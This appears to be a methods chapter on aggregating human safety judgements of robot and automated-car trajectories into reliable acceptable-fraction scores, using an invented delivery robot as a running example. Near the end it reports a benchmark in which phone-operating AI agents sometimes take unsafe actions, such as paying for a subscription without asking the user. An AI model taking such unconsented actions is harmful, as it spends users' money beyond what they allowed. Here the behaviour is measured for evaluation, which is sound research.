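# Aggregating human safety judgements about robot trajectories into reliable scores

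## What is measured when people judge a robot's trajectory for safety?

In a human safety rating, people watch recordings of a machine that moves among people, such as a delivery robot or an automated car, and mark stretches of its behaviour as acceptable or not. An analyst then turns their marks into a summary figure such as "95% of segments acceptable". Researchers use these ratings to compare navigation software, check whether automatic measures agree with human opinion, and train models to predict people's answers. The figure depends on the robot's behaviour, but also on who watched, what they could see and which question they answered.

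### From recording to score

Six things lie between the robot's movement and the published number, and somebody has to make a choice at each of them.

| Step | What it is | What somebody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The recorded course of one robot run, from start to finish | Which runs to record and which to keep |
| Segment | A stretch of a trajectory that raters label as one item | Where to cut, and what view to show |
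| Rating | One person's answer about one segment or trajectory | The question, the permitted answers, the people |
| Segment verdict | The single answer for a segment after its ratings are combined | How many objections make a segment unacceptable, and who settles disputes |
| Trajectory verdict | The single answer for a whole run | Whether one bad segment condemns the run |
| Acceptable fraction | The share of segments or of trajectories whose verdict is "acceptable" | Which of the two shares to report, and for which set of runs |

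Two teams with identical recordings can therefore publish different numbers without either making a mistake. The distinction in the last row causes the most avoidable confusion. If one bad segment is enough to make a whole trajectory unacceptable, "95% of trajectories acceptable" is a much stronger claim than "95% of segments acceptable", and a reader who sees only "95% acceptable" can't tell which is meant.

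Some projects score a whole trajectory without dividing it into segments. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), a driving dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, trained raters look at candidate trajectories for one critical scenario and pick three that differ from each other. Each of the three starts with 10 points, loses some for its faults, and needs at least 6 to count as safe and feasible. This threshold takes the place of a separate verdict. Raters deduct points for needless or sudden braking as well as for collisions and near misses, so the total combines discomfort and danger. A single score for a whole run can also hide when the trouble happened. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) points out that a viewer looking back may give the same overall rating to a drive in which risk peaks briefly and one in which it stays raised throughout.

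### Safety, compliance and task success

Suppose a truck has stopped in its lane, and the automated car behind it crosses a double yellow line to pass, then returns to its lane. The car broke a traffic rule and got where it was going, but whether it behaved safely depends on facts the rule doesn't cover, such as how far away the oncoming traffic was and whether anyone was about to step out in front of the truck.

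From here on, safety means freedom from harm or undue risk, compliance means obeying stated rules, and task success means doing what the operator sent the machine to do. The truck case comes from *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system and dataset for evaluating automated driving. Its annotators labelled a nudge across the double yellow line as reasonable, but they labelled another car unreasonable because it drove in the opposite lane for too long. A check for line crossings alone would treat the two cars alike. A car that waited behind the truck indefinitely would be safe and compliant but would fail its task.

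That third car is a problem for anyone who reports only a safety score. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, scores task success and safety separately because a robot that does nothing may look safe. *SafeStage* (2026), also on robot arms, separates them with arithmetic. For each run, let S be 1 if the robot achieves its goal and 0 otherwise, and let V be 1 if it violates the safety condition and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average of S, and the violation rate is the average of V. The average of S × (1 − V) is the safe success rate, and the average of S × V is the unsafe success rate. Together they add up to the success rate. A low violation rate alone may only mean that the robot seldom acts, or that it fails before it reaches the dangerous part of the job.

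Robots complete tasks unsafely often enough that task success is a poor substitute for a measure of safety. *SafeManip* (2026) reports that between 29% and 42% of runs on one benchmark of household tasks violated at least one safety property, depending on the control program, and that some of those runs completed the task. On a second benchmark, the range was 3% to 27%. Failed runs had roughly 1.7 to 7 times the risk of successful ones at each safety-relevant moment, so success does provide some information about safety. These robot-arm benchmarks use a program to count violations of written conditions, so they measure compliance with safety rules, and their results are only as good as those rules.

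Studies also draw the line between these concepts in different places. *RESONATE* (2026), on service robots moving among people, has one scale for safety and another for "friendliness", meaning compliance with social norms such as keeping to the right in a corridor. Yet its safety scale includes intrusion into a person's personal space, which many people would more readily call rude than dangerous. A rater who is asked only "acceptable or not?" has to decide which of these concepts count, and researchers cannot tell from the answer how the rater decided.

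### Why ask people at all

A robot's sensors or a tracking system in the room can record collisions and distances more precisely than any viewer can. People's judgements are useful because the same distance can be fine in one situation and wrong in another. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, where arriving matters more than politeness. It also suggests that a delivery robot should keep further from people than a robot that guides them.

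Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, collected human scores for 4,402 robot trajectories and compared them with standard measurements on a held-out test set. The smallest distance between robot and person had a linear correlation of 0.009 with the human scores, which is practically none. Its rank correlation was 0.397, so people did tend to prefer more distance, though not in proportion. Collisions with people had a correlation of only −0.385, while a model trained on the human scores reached 0.797. The distance and collision measurements matched the scores less well partly because raters used a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good" to judge the robot's whole performance rather than its safety.

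Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues then gave their model the same set of motions under different descriptions of the robot's task. When the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher, the slowest runs scored near zero. When it was carrying samples of a deadly virus, the model penalised the fastest runs more heavily, and a run had to keep farther from people to score well. These curves are the most vivid illustration of context in this literature, but they show the model's predictions rather than people's ratings. Removing the inputs about urgency and preferred speed raised the model's average error only from 0.160 to 0.162, which suggests that context affected the actual ratings less than the curves imply. The researchers attribute the small difference to inconsistencies in the context values, which they had obtained from a language model.

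Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, grouped 24 real robot runs in two ways, by eleven numerical measures and by the opinions of 70 survey participants. They compared the groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. All eleven measures together scored −0.04. The best subset scored 0.54, but it was selected from 2,047 combinations tested on 24 runs, so its high score is partly due to chance. The measures were worst at capturing how smooth the robot's motion looked.

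Measurements capture some of what people respond to when they judge safety, but miss a good deal. This doesn't justify asking viewers whether the robot touched someone when a sensor has recorded the contact. Human judgements are useful for the aspects of safety that no one has managed to write down as a rule.

### Reliability and validity

Ratings are reliable if the same raters would give the same answers again and other raters would give them too. They are valid if they track what they are meant to measure, which for a safety score is real risk. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, points out that a measure can be reliable without being valid.

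Accidents at any one junction are too rare to count quickly, so road-safety researchers had observers count "conflicts" (near-collisions and evasive manoeuvres), hoping these would stand in for accidents. In *The traffic conflict technique* (1984), observers rated the severity of the same filmed conflicts three times. They shared a stable view of what a serious conflict looked like, but that view matched an objective physical measure of severity only moderately. Their ratings correlated between 0.82 and 0.99 with their own earlier ratings and with each other's, and between 0.43 and 0.66 with the physical measure.

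Lightburn's doctoral thesis, *The development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (1984), compared observers' judgements with accidents. When observers judged film, their individual consistency ranged from 0.30 to 0.91, and selecting the best observers could raise the overall figure to as much as 0.88. Lightburn then sent selected observers to eight urban T-junctions. Conflicts per vehicle correlated 0.79 with accidents per vehicle after she excluded rear-end conflicts, which were frequent but seldom led to reported injuries. This correlation is strong, but the sample is very small, and a correlation across junctions does not show that any single conflict was graded correctly.

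She also tried a cheaper method, asking various groups to judge the risk of the same eight junctions from maps and photographs. Their judgements tended to correlate negatively with accidents. The highest correlation, 0.44, came from driving instructors who visited the sites, and it was not statistically significant. People seem to judge danger much more validly when they watch events and have clear grades to apply than when they have to imagine the events.

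Safety judgements of recorded robots depend just as much on what the viewer can see. Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, showed 21 people pairs of simulated car trajectories in a simplified view from above. All 21 rejected the trajectory that hit a car, and 20 rejected the one that hit a pedestrian. But 7 of the 20 who answered a third question chose the trajectory that hit a cyclist. The researchers think the cyclist may have been hard to make out in the drawing. If so, asking those seven people again might well produce the same answers and make them look reliable.

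*The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025), a questionnaire about how dangerous a robot seems, warns that perceived and actual danger do not match perfectly. It gives the example of skid training for new drivers, after which crash rates go up, possibly because the training makes drivers feel safer than they are.

### What counts as the truth

To say that a rater made an error, one needs a right answer to compare with. Projects take it from at least three places.

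Physical harm is the obvious standard for safety, but it is the hardest to use because most dangerous behaviour ends without injury. Lightburn found about 275 conflicts for every accident at the T-junctions she studied. A standard that counted only injuries would treat nearly every near miss as safe. In practice, "harm" therefore has to mean risk of harm, which somebody has to estimate.

Many projects therefore use an expert panel. In *RoboGaze* (2026), which evaluates AI-generated videos of robots, two trained annotators label each clip independently. A senior annotator, chosen for high agreement in a calibration round, then merges their labels under written rules. This gives every clip a definite label, but the label reflects only that panel's judgement. Experts can also disagree widely, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found for the safety of mental-health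 chatbots. Three experts rated the same responses, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. They disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and their disagreement was systematic because they worked from different clinical frameworks. Engineers will presumably agree more than that when judging a robot that has hit a shelf, but they may not agree more about how close is too close.

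The third standard is the public's view. Trepella and colleagues treat their survey as the benchmark for calibrating numerical measures, although they acknowledge that people who watch an animation do not experience sharing a room with the robot.

The seven people who chose the cyclist collision made an error if the score is meant to measure physical harm. If it is meant to measure the public's view, their answers are part of the benchmark, and an automatic check that rejects the collision conflicts with 35% of the benchmark. If five more people had chosen the collision, a majority rule would have made it the preferred trajectory.

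### The running example

Once a standard for acceptability is fixed, prevalence is the true share of unacceptable trajectories in the set that people judge. Sensitivity is the probability that a rater flags a truly unacceptable trajectory, and specificity is the probability that a rater passes a truly acceptable one. Neither sensitivity nor specificity alone is enough to assess a rater, since a rater who flags everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

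The following chapters apply each method to one invented delivery robot. Its operator has recorded 100 trajectories and cut each into 10 segments. Three raters judge each of the 1,000 segments, giving 3,000 ratings. By the operator's chosen standard, 50 segments are truly unacceptable, so prevalence is 5% and the true acceptable fraction is 95%. Each rater has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. All of these numbers are made up.

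On average, a single rater who judged all 1,000 segments would produce the following counts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unacceptable | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Truly acceptable | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 82.5 | 917.5 | 1,000 |

This rater would flag 70% of the 50 bad segments, missing 15, and would wrongly flag 5% of the 950 good ones, or about 48. More than half of the flags would be false alarms because there are 19 good segments for every bad one. The rater would report that 91.75% of segments are acceptable, below the true 95%.

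A further assumption is that the three raters' errors are independent given the truth. Among the truly unacceptable segments, knowing that one rater missed a segment doesn't help predict whether another will miss it, and the same holds for false alarms among the acceptable ones. This assumption makes the arithmetic easy, but it is doubtful because a cyclist who is hard to see in the recording is hard to see for all three raters. A later chapter examines what happens when the assumption fails.

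## How should a trajectory be cut into segments and shown to raters?

The delivery robot's operator cut each trajectory into 10 segments. The cuts could be placed in many ways, and a rater's answer depends on which segment they see. From here on, we assume that each trajectory lasts 150 seconds and that the operator cut it every 15 seconds.

### Units of labelling

Cutting at fixed time intervals takes little work because nobody has to watch the recording first. It also gives every second of operation the same weight, so the acceptable fraction is the share of operating time in segments rated acceptable. But the cuts can fall anywhere, including the middle of a near miss. A 3-second near miss that is equally likely to begin at any moment of the run has about an 18% chance of being split by one of the nine cuts.

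Suppose the operator's 50 unacceptable segments come from 50 such near misses. About nine of them would lie across a cut. For the same robot behaviour, the operator would count 59 unacceptable segments and report 94.1% acceptable if raters flag both halves, or count 41 and report 95.9% if neither half looks bad enough on its own.

Cutting trajectories into 4-second windows would split three quarters of these near misses. Short windows also hide faults that come from an action lasting too long. Any 4 seconds of a car staying too long in the opposite lane look much like 4 seconds of a car briefly passing a stopped truck. The automatic evaluator in *RoboGaze* starts with 4-second windows, then joins neighbouring windows that belong to the same subtask, such as grasping an object.

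Cutting at events keeps each manoeuvre whole, but people disagree about where a manoeuvre begins. In *Annotation of Car Trajectories based on Driving Patterns* (Moosavi, Omidvar-Tehrani and colleagues, 2017), seven annotators marked the ends of turns, merges, slow-downs and similar patterns in 50 recorded car trips, with two annotators per trip. They worked from a map and graphs of speed and heading. Even when marks up to 200 metres apart counted as a match, which is about seven seconds of motorway driving, the disagreement remained large.

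To settle the differences, one person reviewed each trip using the annotators' marks and suggestions from a simple program, then produced a final set of segments. The researchers did this merging under two sets of rules.

| | Strict merging | Easy merging |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns kept | All, including a slow-down inside a loop | Main patterns only |
| Smallest change of speed that counts | 5 mph | 10 mph |
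| Shortest continuous change of direction that counts | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Average segments per trip | 49 | 27 |
| Average working time per trip | 25 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

The same dangerous swerve would therefore be one segment in 49 or one in 27. Moosavi and colleagues report that merging raised kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, from 0.44 to about 0.60. But the higher figure compares the merged result with the annotators whose marks went into it, so it doesn't show that two people working separately would agree that well. The annotators were also labelling types of manoeuvre rather than safety.

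Event-based segments are also a problem for a safety score because they leave out anything that nobody counts as an event, such as a robot standing in a doorway for a minute, and because the total number of segments becomes a matter of opinion.

A team that already knows what the danger is can judge only one critical moment. *SafeStage* uses a program to do this for some of its robot-arm tasks. In one, a bottle stands on a coffee can, and the critical moment is when the can first moves in a way that could topple the bottle. The run is unsafe if the robot hasn't dealt with the bottle by then. Waymo's raters also judge what a car should do from one critical moment in each scenario. This takes little of the raters' time, but somebody has to identify the hazard beforehand, and raters won't judge hazards that nobody expected. The scores also cover only dangerous moments, so "80% acceptable" at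 critical moments can't be compared with "80% acceptable" across ordinary segments.

Rating whole trajectories takes the fewest answers. It would give the delivery robot's operator 100 items instead of 1,000, and raters could consider the purpose of the run. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues used this approach with 182 real and 4,245 simulated trajectories. However, an engineer who learns that a run was unacceptable doesn't know which second to look at.

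### Clip length and agreement

*RoboGaze* has useful evidence on clip length because its 914 clips run from about 5 to 149 seconds. Two annotators per clip marked the start, end and severity (from 1 to 5) of every failure.

| Clip length | Number of clips | Agreement on whether the clip contains a failure (kappa) | Overlap of marked spans | Agreement on severity (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 s | 619 | .77 | .64 | .61 |
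| 15–40 s | 165 | .71 | .56 | .55 |
| 40–80 s | 95 | .67 | .54 | .51 |
| Over 80 s | 35 | .63 | .50 | .46 |

Overlap is the time both annotators marked divided by the time at least one of them marked. Two 3-second spans that start one second apart have an overlap of .50. Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

All three measures fall as clips get longer, as one would expect if raters lose track of long recordings. But the researchers did not cut the same recording to different lengths, so some of the fall may come from harder scenes. For instance, clips of two-armed robots tended to be the longest. Only 35 clips exceed 80 seconds. The annotators were also watching AI-generated video for many kinds of failure, such as unfinished tasks or a gripper passing through a cup, and the researchers explicitly excluded safety. I think the results favor short segments but don't support any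 particular length.

Labels are harder to merge when the marked spans have vague edges. Under *RoboGaze*'s written rules, two spans count as one event if their overlap is at least .60, and as two otherwise. In clips longer than 15 seconds, the average overlap was below .60, so applying the rule literally could count one failure as two.

Marking exact edges also takes a lot of time. *RoboGaze*'s annotators watched a clip once for the gist and again for possible failures, then moved back and forth at reduced speed to set each edge to a tenth of a second. Going through this process once took roughly 24 times the length of the clip, and the whole project took about 456 hours. The delivery robot's 100 trajectories last a little over four hours. At the same rate, three raters would need 300 hours in total to mark exact spans, compared with 12.5 hours to watch every segment once. A team that only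 needs a yes or no for each segment has little reason to spend the extra time.

### What the rater can see

Trepella and colleagues tracked the positions of a wheeled robot and the people around it in a laboratory, then turned the recordings into animations seen from above. They staged eight situations, such as passing in a corridor, and ran each three times with different control settings. The ratings from their 70 participants differed significantly between the three runs in every situation, so the animations showed enough for people to tell the settings apart. The researchers think the view from above made speeds, distances and smoothness clear.

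An animation of this kind leaves out a pedestrian's startled face and the feeling of sharing a room with the robot. Nobody in the study rated camera footage of the same runs, so how much the view changed the ratings is unknown. The questions also concerned unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight, which are related to safety but don't measure it.

Camera footage shows reactions and obstacles, but it makes depth hard to judge, and the robot's own body can block the view of a small gap. *SafeStage* warns that people watching its rendered videos may miss brief contacts and small clearances, so it treats their labels as a visual check rather than a perfect reference. Still pictures are worse, since 16 evenly spaced frames from *RoboGaze*'s long clips miss 68% of the failures that annotators marked. *RoboGaze*'s annotators could also record that the frames were not enough to decide,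 for instance because something blocked the view. These entries made up 6% of all events, and without this option the annotators would have had to guess.

Whether a segment is acceptable can depend on what happened before it. If a clip begins after the robot has lifted the coffee can, the rater can't know that a bottle was standing on it. What happens afterwards matters too, so *SafeStage* keeps its simulation running for five seconds after the robot reaches its goal, in case something slides or falls. Raters also need to know what the robot was trying to do. *RoboGaze* showed annotators the task instruction with each clip, but not which system had produced the clip. Raters of a delivery robot likewise shouldn't know which software version they are watching.

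Slow motion makes a brief contact easier to find, but it may also change how raters judge it. Most of the evidence comes from football. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees tended to choose more severe sanctions when they watched in slow motion, and the effect was clear for high-impact tackles. One explanation is that the player seems to have had more time to think when the video is slowed. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, showed 80 elite officials 60 incidents at normal and quarter speed. Speed affected their decisions, but slow motion did not consistently bias them in one direction.

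Some of this may not apply to robots, since they don't foul anyone on purpose. Still, a viewer watching in slow motion could easily overestimate how long the robot had to brake. Given the mixed results, it seems safest to have all raters judge at normal speed.

### Whether to show the outcome

Suppose the delivery robot rolls across a driveway while a van is reversing, and the driver happens to brake in time. Raters who see the van stop may judge the robot more kindly than raters who see a collision, although the robot's decision was the same. This would be outcome bias, which makes the same decision seem worse when it happens to turn out badly. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes it from hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem to have been more likely once people know that it happened.

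*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset covering more than 2,000 people, includes a repeat of a classic experiment on outcome bias. Respondents rated a physician's decision to operate on a heart patient from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The average rating was 1.66 among people told that the operation had succeeded and 0.88 among those told that the patient had died. The gap was similar in a later wave of the survey.

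In *The Propensity Effect*, participants judged traffic accidents from either a text with diagrams or a computer animation, and hindsight bias was more than twice as strong with the animation. Raters nearly always watch robot trajectories on video, so they may be especially prone to this bias.

Stopping the clip before the outcome can produce the opposite error. *The Visualization Trap* (Roese and Vohs, 2010) explains that people who watched an animation of a driver's mistake without the accident were more likely to say they could see a serious accident coming than people who saw the accident. The effect appeared only when people judged close in time to the outcome, and was absent when they paged through still pictures at their own pace. A clip that stops just before the van reaches the robot might therefore make raters too harsh.

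Ending the clip earlier should avoid some of this. *Hazard Perception and Prediction test for walking, riding a bike and driving* describes clips that cut to black as the hazard starts to develop, for example when a pedestrian steps into the road. This is a precedent for the editing, but the test measures whether people can predict what happens next, so it doesn't show that safety ratings improve.

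Knowing the outcome may also change where people mark the start of danger. Calvillo and Gomes (2010), in *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents*, asked people to stop an animation when they became certain of an accident. Others first watched the whole animation, then stopped it where they thought a first-time viewer would become certain. This second group stopped it closer to the accident. Because the two groups also had different tasks, outcome knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

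It would be cheaper to tell raters to ignore the outcome, but the evidence on such instructions is mixed:

- *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes a mock-jury experiment about a flood. Without knowledge of the flood, 24% of participants said the city should hire attendants for the coming winter. With that knowledge, 56.9% said it should have done so, and a special instruction against hindsight did not remove the gap.
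- In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome gave it an average probability of 58.85%. When the researchers then asked for a foresight view, the average fell to 49.22%. People can apparently adjust a probability on request, though that is a different task from deciding whether somebody was at fault.
- Roese and Vohs (2012) report that hindsight bias can shrink when people consider other possible causes of the outcome.

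Professional experience doesn't remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a study in which professional judges who knew about a harm thought it more foreseeable, and were more likely to find negligence, than judges who didn't.

Raters have to see the outcome if they are judging actual harm, but if they are judging risk, they should answer before seeing it. They can then watch the rest and record any harm separately, leaving the first answer unchanged. Because someone has to choose where to pause, it makes sense to pause mainly where the robot's log shows signs of trouble. But some ordinary segments should also include pauses, or raters will soon learn that a pause means danger.

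### A specification for the delivery robot

The operator could write down the following rules before labelling starts.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Segment length | Cut every 15 seconds from the start of the run. |
| Overlap | The 15-second stretches that count towards the score do not overlap. |
| Context | Show 5 seconds before and 5 seconds after, inside a grey border. State the robot's task, but not its software version. |
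| View | Show camera footage and a top-down view side by side, in step with each other. |
| Speed | Raters give their verdict at normal speed. They may use slow motion afterwards to locate a contact, but may not change the verdict. |
| Outcome | If the log shows hard braking or a person within 1 metre, pause as the hazard begins and ask for a verdict on the risk before showing the rest. Pause an equal number of ordinary segments at random points. |
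| Boundary events | Raters mark when a fault begins, and it counts in the segment where it begins. If it continues for 5 seconds or more after the cut, it counts in the next segment too. |
| Marks on both sides of a cut | The median mark decides. If only two raters marked the fault, use the earlier mark. |

The last rule matters because raters may mark the same event in different segments. If one rater marks a near miss at 14.5 seconds, another marks it at 15.5 seconds and the third misses it, each segment receives one objection out of three. A majority rule would then pass both segments, although two of the three raters saw the danger.

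The five seconds of context let a rater see all of any short event that begins in the segment, and a 3-second near miss still counts only once. The operator could instead overlap neighbouring segments by 3 seconds, but this would create about a quarter more segments, and an event inside the overlap could count twice. Adding context also increases the three raters' viewing time from 12.5 hours to about 21, because each clip now lasts 25 seconds.

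No study cited here tested these exact values, so the delivery robot's operator should try them on a small batch first. *RoboGaze* finalized its written rules after a 30-clip trial, before the main labelling began. If the operator changed the segment length halfway through labelling, the earlier and later fractions would not measure the same thing.

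## What should raters be asked, and who should they be?

After fixing the segments and the view, the operator chooses what question to ask raters. A rater could truthfully describe the same clip as "acceptable", "3 out of 5" or "better than the other one", but only "acceptable" counts directly towards the fraction judged acceptable.

### Answer formats

| Format | Example question | What the answers support | What they can't support |
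|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Was the robot's behaviour in this segment acceptable?" | A share of acceptable segments | Any distinction between a slight fault and a near disaster |
| Graded severity | "How serious was the worst moment, from 0 (no fault) to 4 (it could have badly hurt someone)?" | A ranking of faults, with a choice of cut-offs | An acceptable fraction, until somebody picks the cut-off |
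| Rubric with deductions | "Start at 10. Take off 2 for a needless hard stop and 5 for passing within half a metre of a person." | A total with itemised reasons | Judgements on faults that nobody foresaw when writing the rubric |
| Slider | "Place the marker between 'extremely unsafe' and 'extremely safe'." | Averages, and correlations with sensor measurements | A shared meaning for any one position |
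| Choice between two | "Which of these two runs was safer?" | A ranking of runs or software versions | Any claim that either run was safe |

Answers to a yes-or-no question don't show how much risk each rater will accept. Two people may agree that the robot passed a pedestrian with 60 centimetres to spare, and on how risky that was, yet give opposite answers because one is more cautious. It helps to write down what counts as safe. When reviewers labelled 240 runs for *SafeStage*, they saw each task's safety requirement along with the video.

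Graded answers keep more information if each grade has a description. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) gave participants written descriptions of all five points on its scale. But each rating combined whether the robot followed its instruction with how smoothly it moved. That may suit a comparison of control programs, but a safety rating that also covered style would make dangerous moments harder to identify.

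Adding up separate scores can do the same. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) scores an AI system's written replies using a weighted total, with safety making up 30%. If each score runs from 0 to 3, a reply with 0 for safety and full marks for everything else loses 0.30 of the total. A reply with 2 out of 3 on everything loses 0.33, so the unsafe reply ranks higher. A deduction rubric such as Waymo's has this weakness too, unless one serious fault loses enough points to fail the run.

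Choosing between two runs is easier than placing one on a scale, and people can do it without agreeing on a standard. Comparing pairs also works when test conditions vary. *RoboArena* (2025) lets different institutions compare pairs of robot control programs on whatever tasks and scenes they have, then combines the results into one ranking.

Choices between trajectories don't by themselves show where acceptable behaviour begins, because they depend only on differences in value. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) writes R(ξ) for the value that a person places on trajectory ξ. If the person makes no mistakes, choosing ξ₁ over ξ₂ means that R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂) ≥ 0. Subtracting 100 from every value leaves all the differences unchanged, so the same choices fit both sets of values. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators picked the better robot in 200 pairs of videos. In 67 of those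 pairs, both robots had failed the task, so the one picked as better had failed too.

A reference run that people already accept can fill the gap. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) has annotators compare two driving trajectories and label any additional threat. If the operator knows that one trajectory is acceptable, a label of "no additional threat" is some evidence about the safety of the other.

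### The Reasonable Crowd

The largest set of comparisons between drives discussed here comes from Motional, a developer of automated cars. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 drives through them. They showed 65 annotators pairs of drives through the same scenario and asked which was more reasonable. The annotators made 40,560 choices about 1,682 pairs, an average of 24 per pair.

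The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into right answers. It gives each drive a score s such that the probability of people preferring drive 1 to drive 2 is e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂). The drive with the higher score counted as the more reasonable one. They then tested whether 14 driving rules could predict these answers. The rules covered collisions, distance from pedestrians and vehicles, yielding, speed and lane keeping, and each drive received a number for how badly it had broken each rule.

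A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, picked the right drive in 82.3% of pairs. Experts had also ranked the rules by importance without seeing the choices. Their ranking was right in 78.9% of the pairs it could decide, but it left 118 pairs undecided. The median annotator was right 84.1% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the annotators because their choices helped determine the right answers.

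Accuracy depended heavily on how far people agreed with each other:

| Share of annotators on the majority side | Pairs | Random forest's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 82.7% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 93.3% |

Fewer than half of the pairs had more than 90% agreement among annotators. Annotators disagreed in some cases because the pictures didn't show clearly whether a collision had happened. But Helou and colleagues also collected many answers per pair because they believe there is no objectively best way to drive.

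In one pair, the car hit another vehicle in one drive and a pedestrian in the other. Twenty-nine of 34 annotators preferred the drive that hit the vehicle, while the random forest chose the one that hit the pedestrian. The annotators' choice is sensible, but it shows that a drive can win an 85% majority even though it includes a crash. Only about 4% of the drives broke none of the 14 rules, and the researchers warn that the drives do not represent safe behaviour.

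The choices were more useful for correcting the rules. All 14 annotators who saw one pair rejected a drive that changed lanes to stay farther from a pedestrian beside the road, which suggests that the rule demanded too much distance. In another pair, all 14 preferred a drive that went slightly onto the wrong side of the road over one that passed very close to a vehicle on the right, although the experts had ranked the wrong-side rule higher.

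### What raters overlook

People can only judge what they notice. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) began *FARPLS* by watching 12 people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans from a table into bins. Each person judged 36 pairs, then explained their choices while watching a recording of their screen. All 12 put either safety or efficiency first, but one missed a minor collision between a can and the table. Eight knew too little about the robot to set criteria that would cover every new situation. One of them thought knocking a can over was a serious fault until he saw that the robot could still pick it up. Some participants became bored and mentally tired, even though the sessions averaged only 15 minutes.

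Lyu and colleagues then built a labelling system to deal with these problems. It shows two videos side by side, with buttons that jump to moments such as a collision or the release of the can. A chart below the videos shows how unusual a run is on its most extreme feature, such as path length. The system starts with pairs that cover very different behaviour, so that raters learn the range early. It occasionally repeats an earlier pair, then praises the rater if the answer is the same or suggests a rest if it isn't.

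In a test with 42 new participants, half used this system and half used a plain display of two videos.

| | Plain display | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on 10 repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Time for all 115 pairs | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Confidence in own labels, from 1 to 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 |

The gain in consistency was statistically significant, but rating took 39% more time. The difference in confidence was not significant, so the less consistent group seemed mostly unaware of its inconsistency. In interviews, 14 of the 21 people with the plain display said they had not considered contact force, which the videos couldn't show, but none had ignored collisions.

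People can become more consistent without judging better, because a chart that highlights one feature may lead them to choose by that feature every time, whether or not it matters. The researchers also changed the display, the order and the feedback together, so it is unclear which change helped. For a safety score, the buttons seem more useful than the chart because they show the rater where to look without suggesting how unusual a run is.

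### Ties and "cannot tell"

A rater who can't choose between two runs may think them equally good, or may not have seen the moment that mattered. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026), a comparison of two AI systems, offered "Tie" and "Can't tell" as separate answers. Robot comparisons often need both answers, since a pedestrian may be hidden in one of the videos.

Sources disagree about whether to allow ties. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated people who answer "no preference" when a difference is small, and gave half of each such vote to either side. This made the results more precise but understated the real differences. Suppose 10 people choose run A, 4 choose run B and 6 have no preference. Splitting those 6 votes gives A 65%. If the 6 had to choose and 5 leaned slightly towards A, it would get 75%.

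Raters who judge one segment at a time should be able to answer "cannot tell", and those answers should be counted separately. Without that option, a rater whose view is blocked will probably pass the segment, since most segments are fine, and missing evidence then counts as good behaviour. Dropping all the "cannot tell" segments can also distort the fraction that pass.

### The robot that does nothing

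Like the robot arms described earlier, a delivery robot can look safe merely because it does nothing. The clearest measurement of this problem comes from software agents that operate phones. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 700 moments at which an agent's next action could cause harm. In one, a user has asked for a song and the screen shows that a paid subscription is required. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping "subscribe" is unsafe. An agent that opens another page instead has done neither, and the researchers label this outcome separately.

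They could score 684 of the moments automatically. Three of the eight agents show why the extra label matters:

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | Harmless (safe or neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |

If agents were ranked only by how rarely they caused harm, AutoGLM 9B would come second of the eight, though it took the safe action less than a fifth of the time. Agents would also score as safer on this measure without the screenshots they need to see what they are doing. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots in a further test on about 200 of the moments, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while "neither" rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

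People can apply the three labels fairly consistently. Two experts who worked separately agreed on 86.1% of a representative sample of 158 outputs.

The same thing could happen to the delivery robot. Suppose a faulty update makes it stall in 400 of the 1,000 segments, spread evenly over good and bad moments, and no stall endangers anyone. The number of unacceptable segments would fall from 50 to 30, all among the 600 without a stall, and the acceptable fraction would rise from 95% to 97%.

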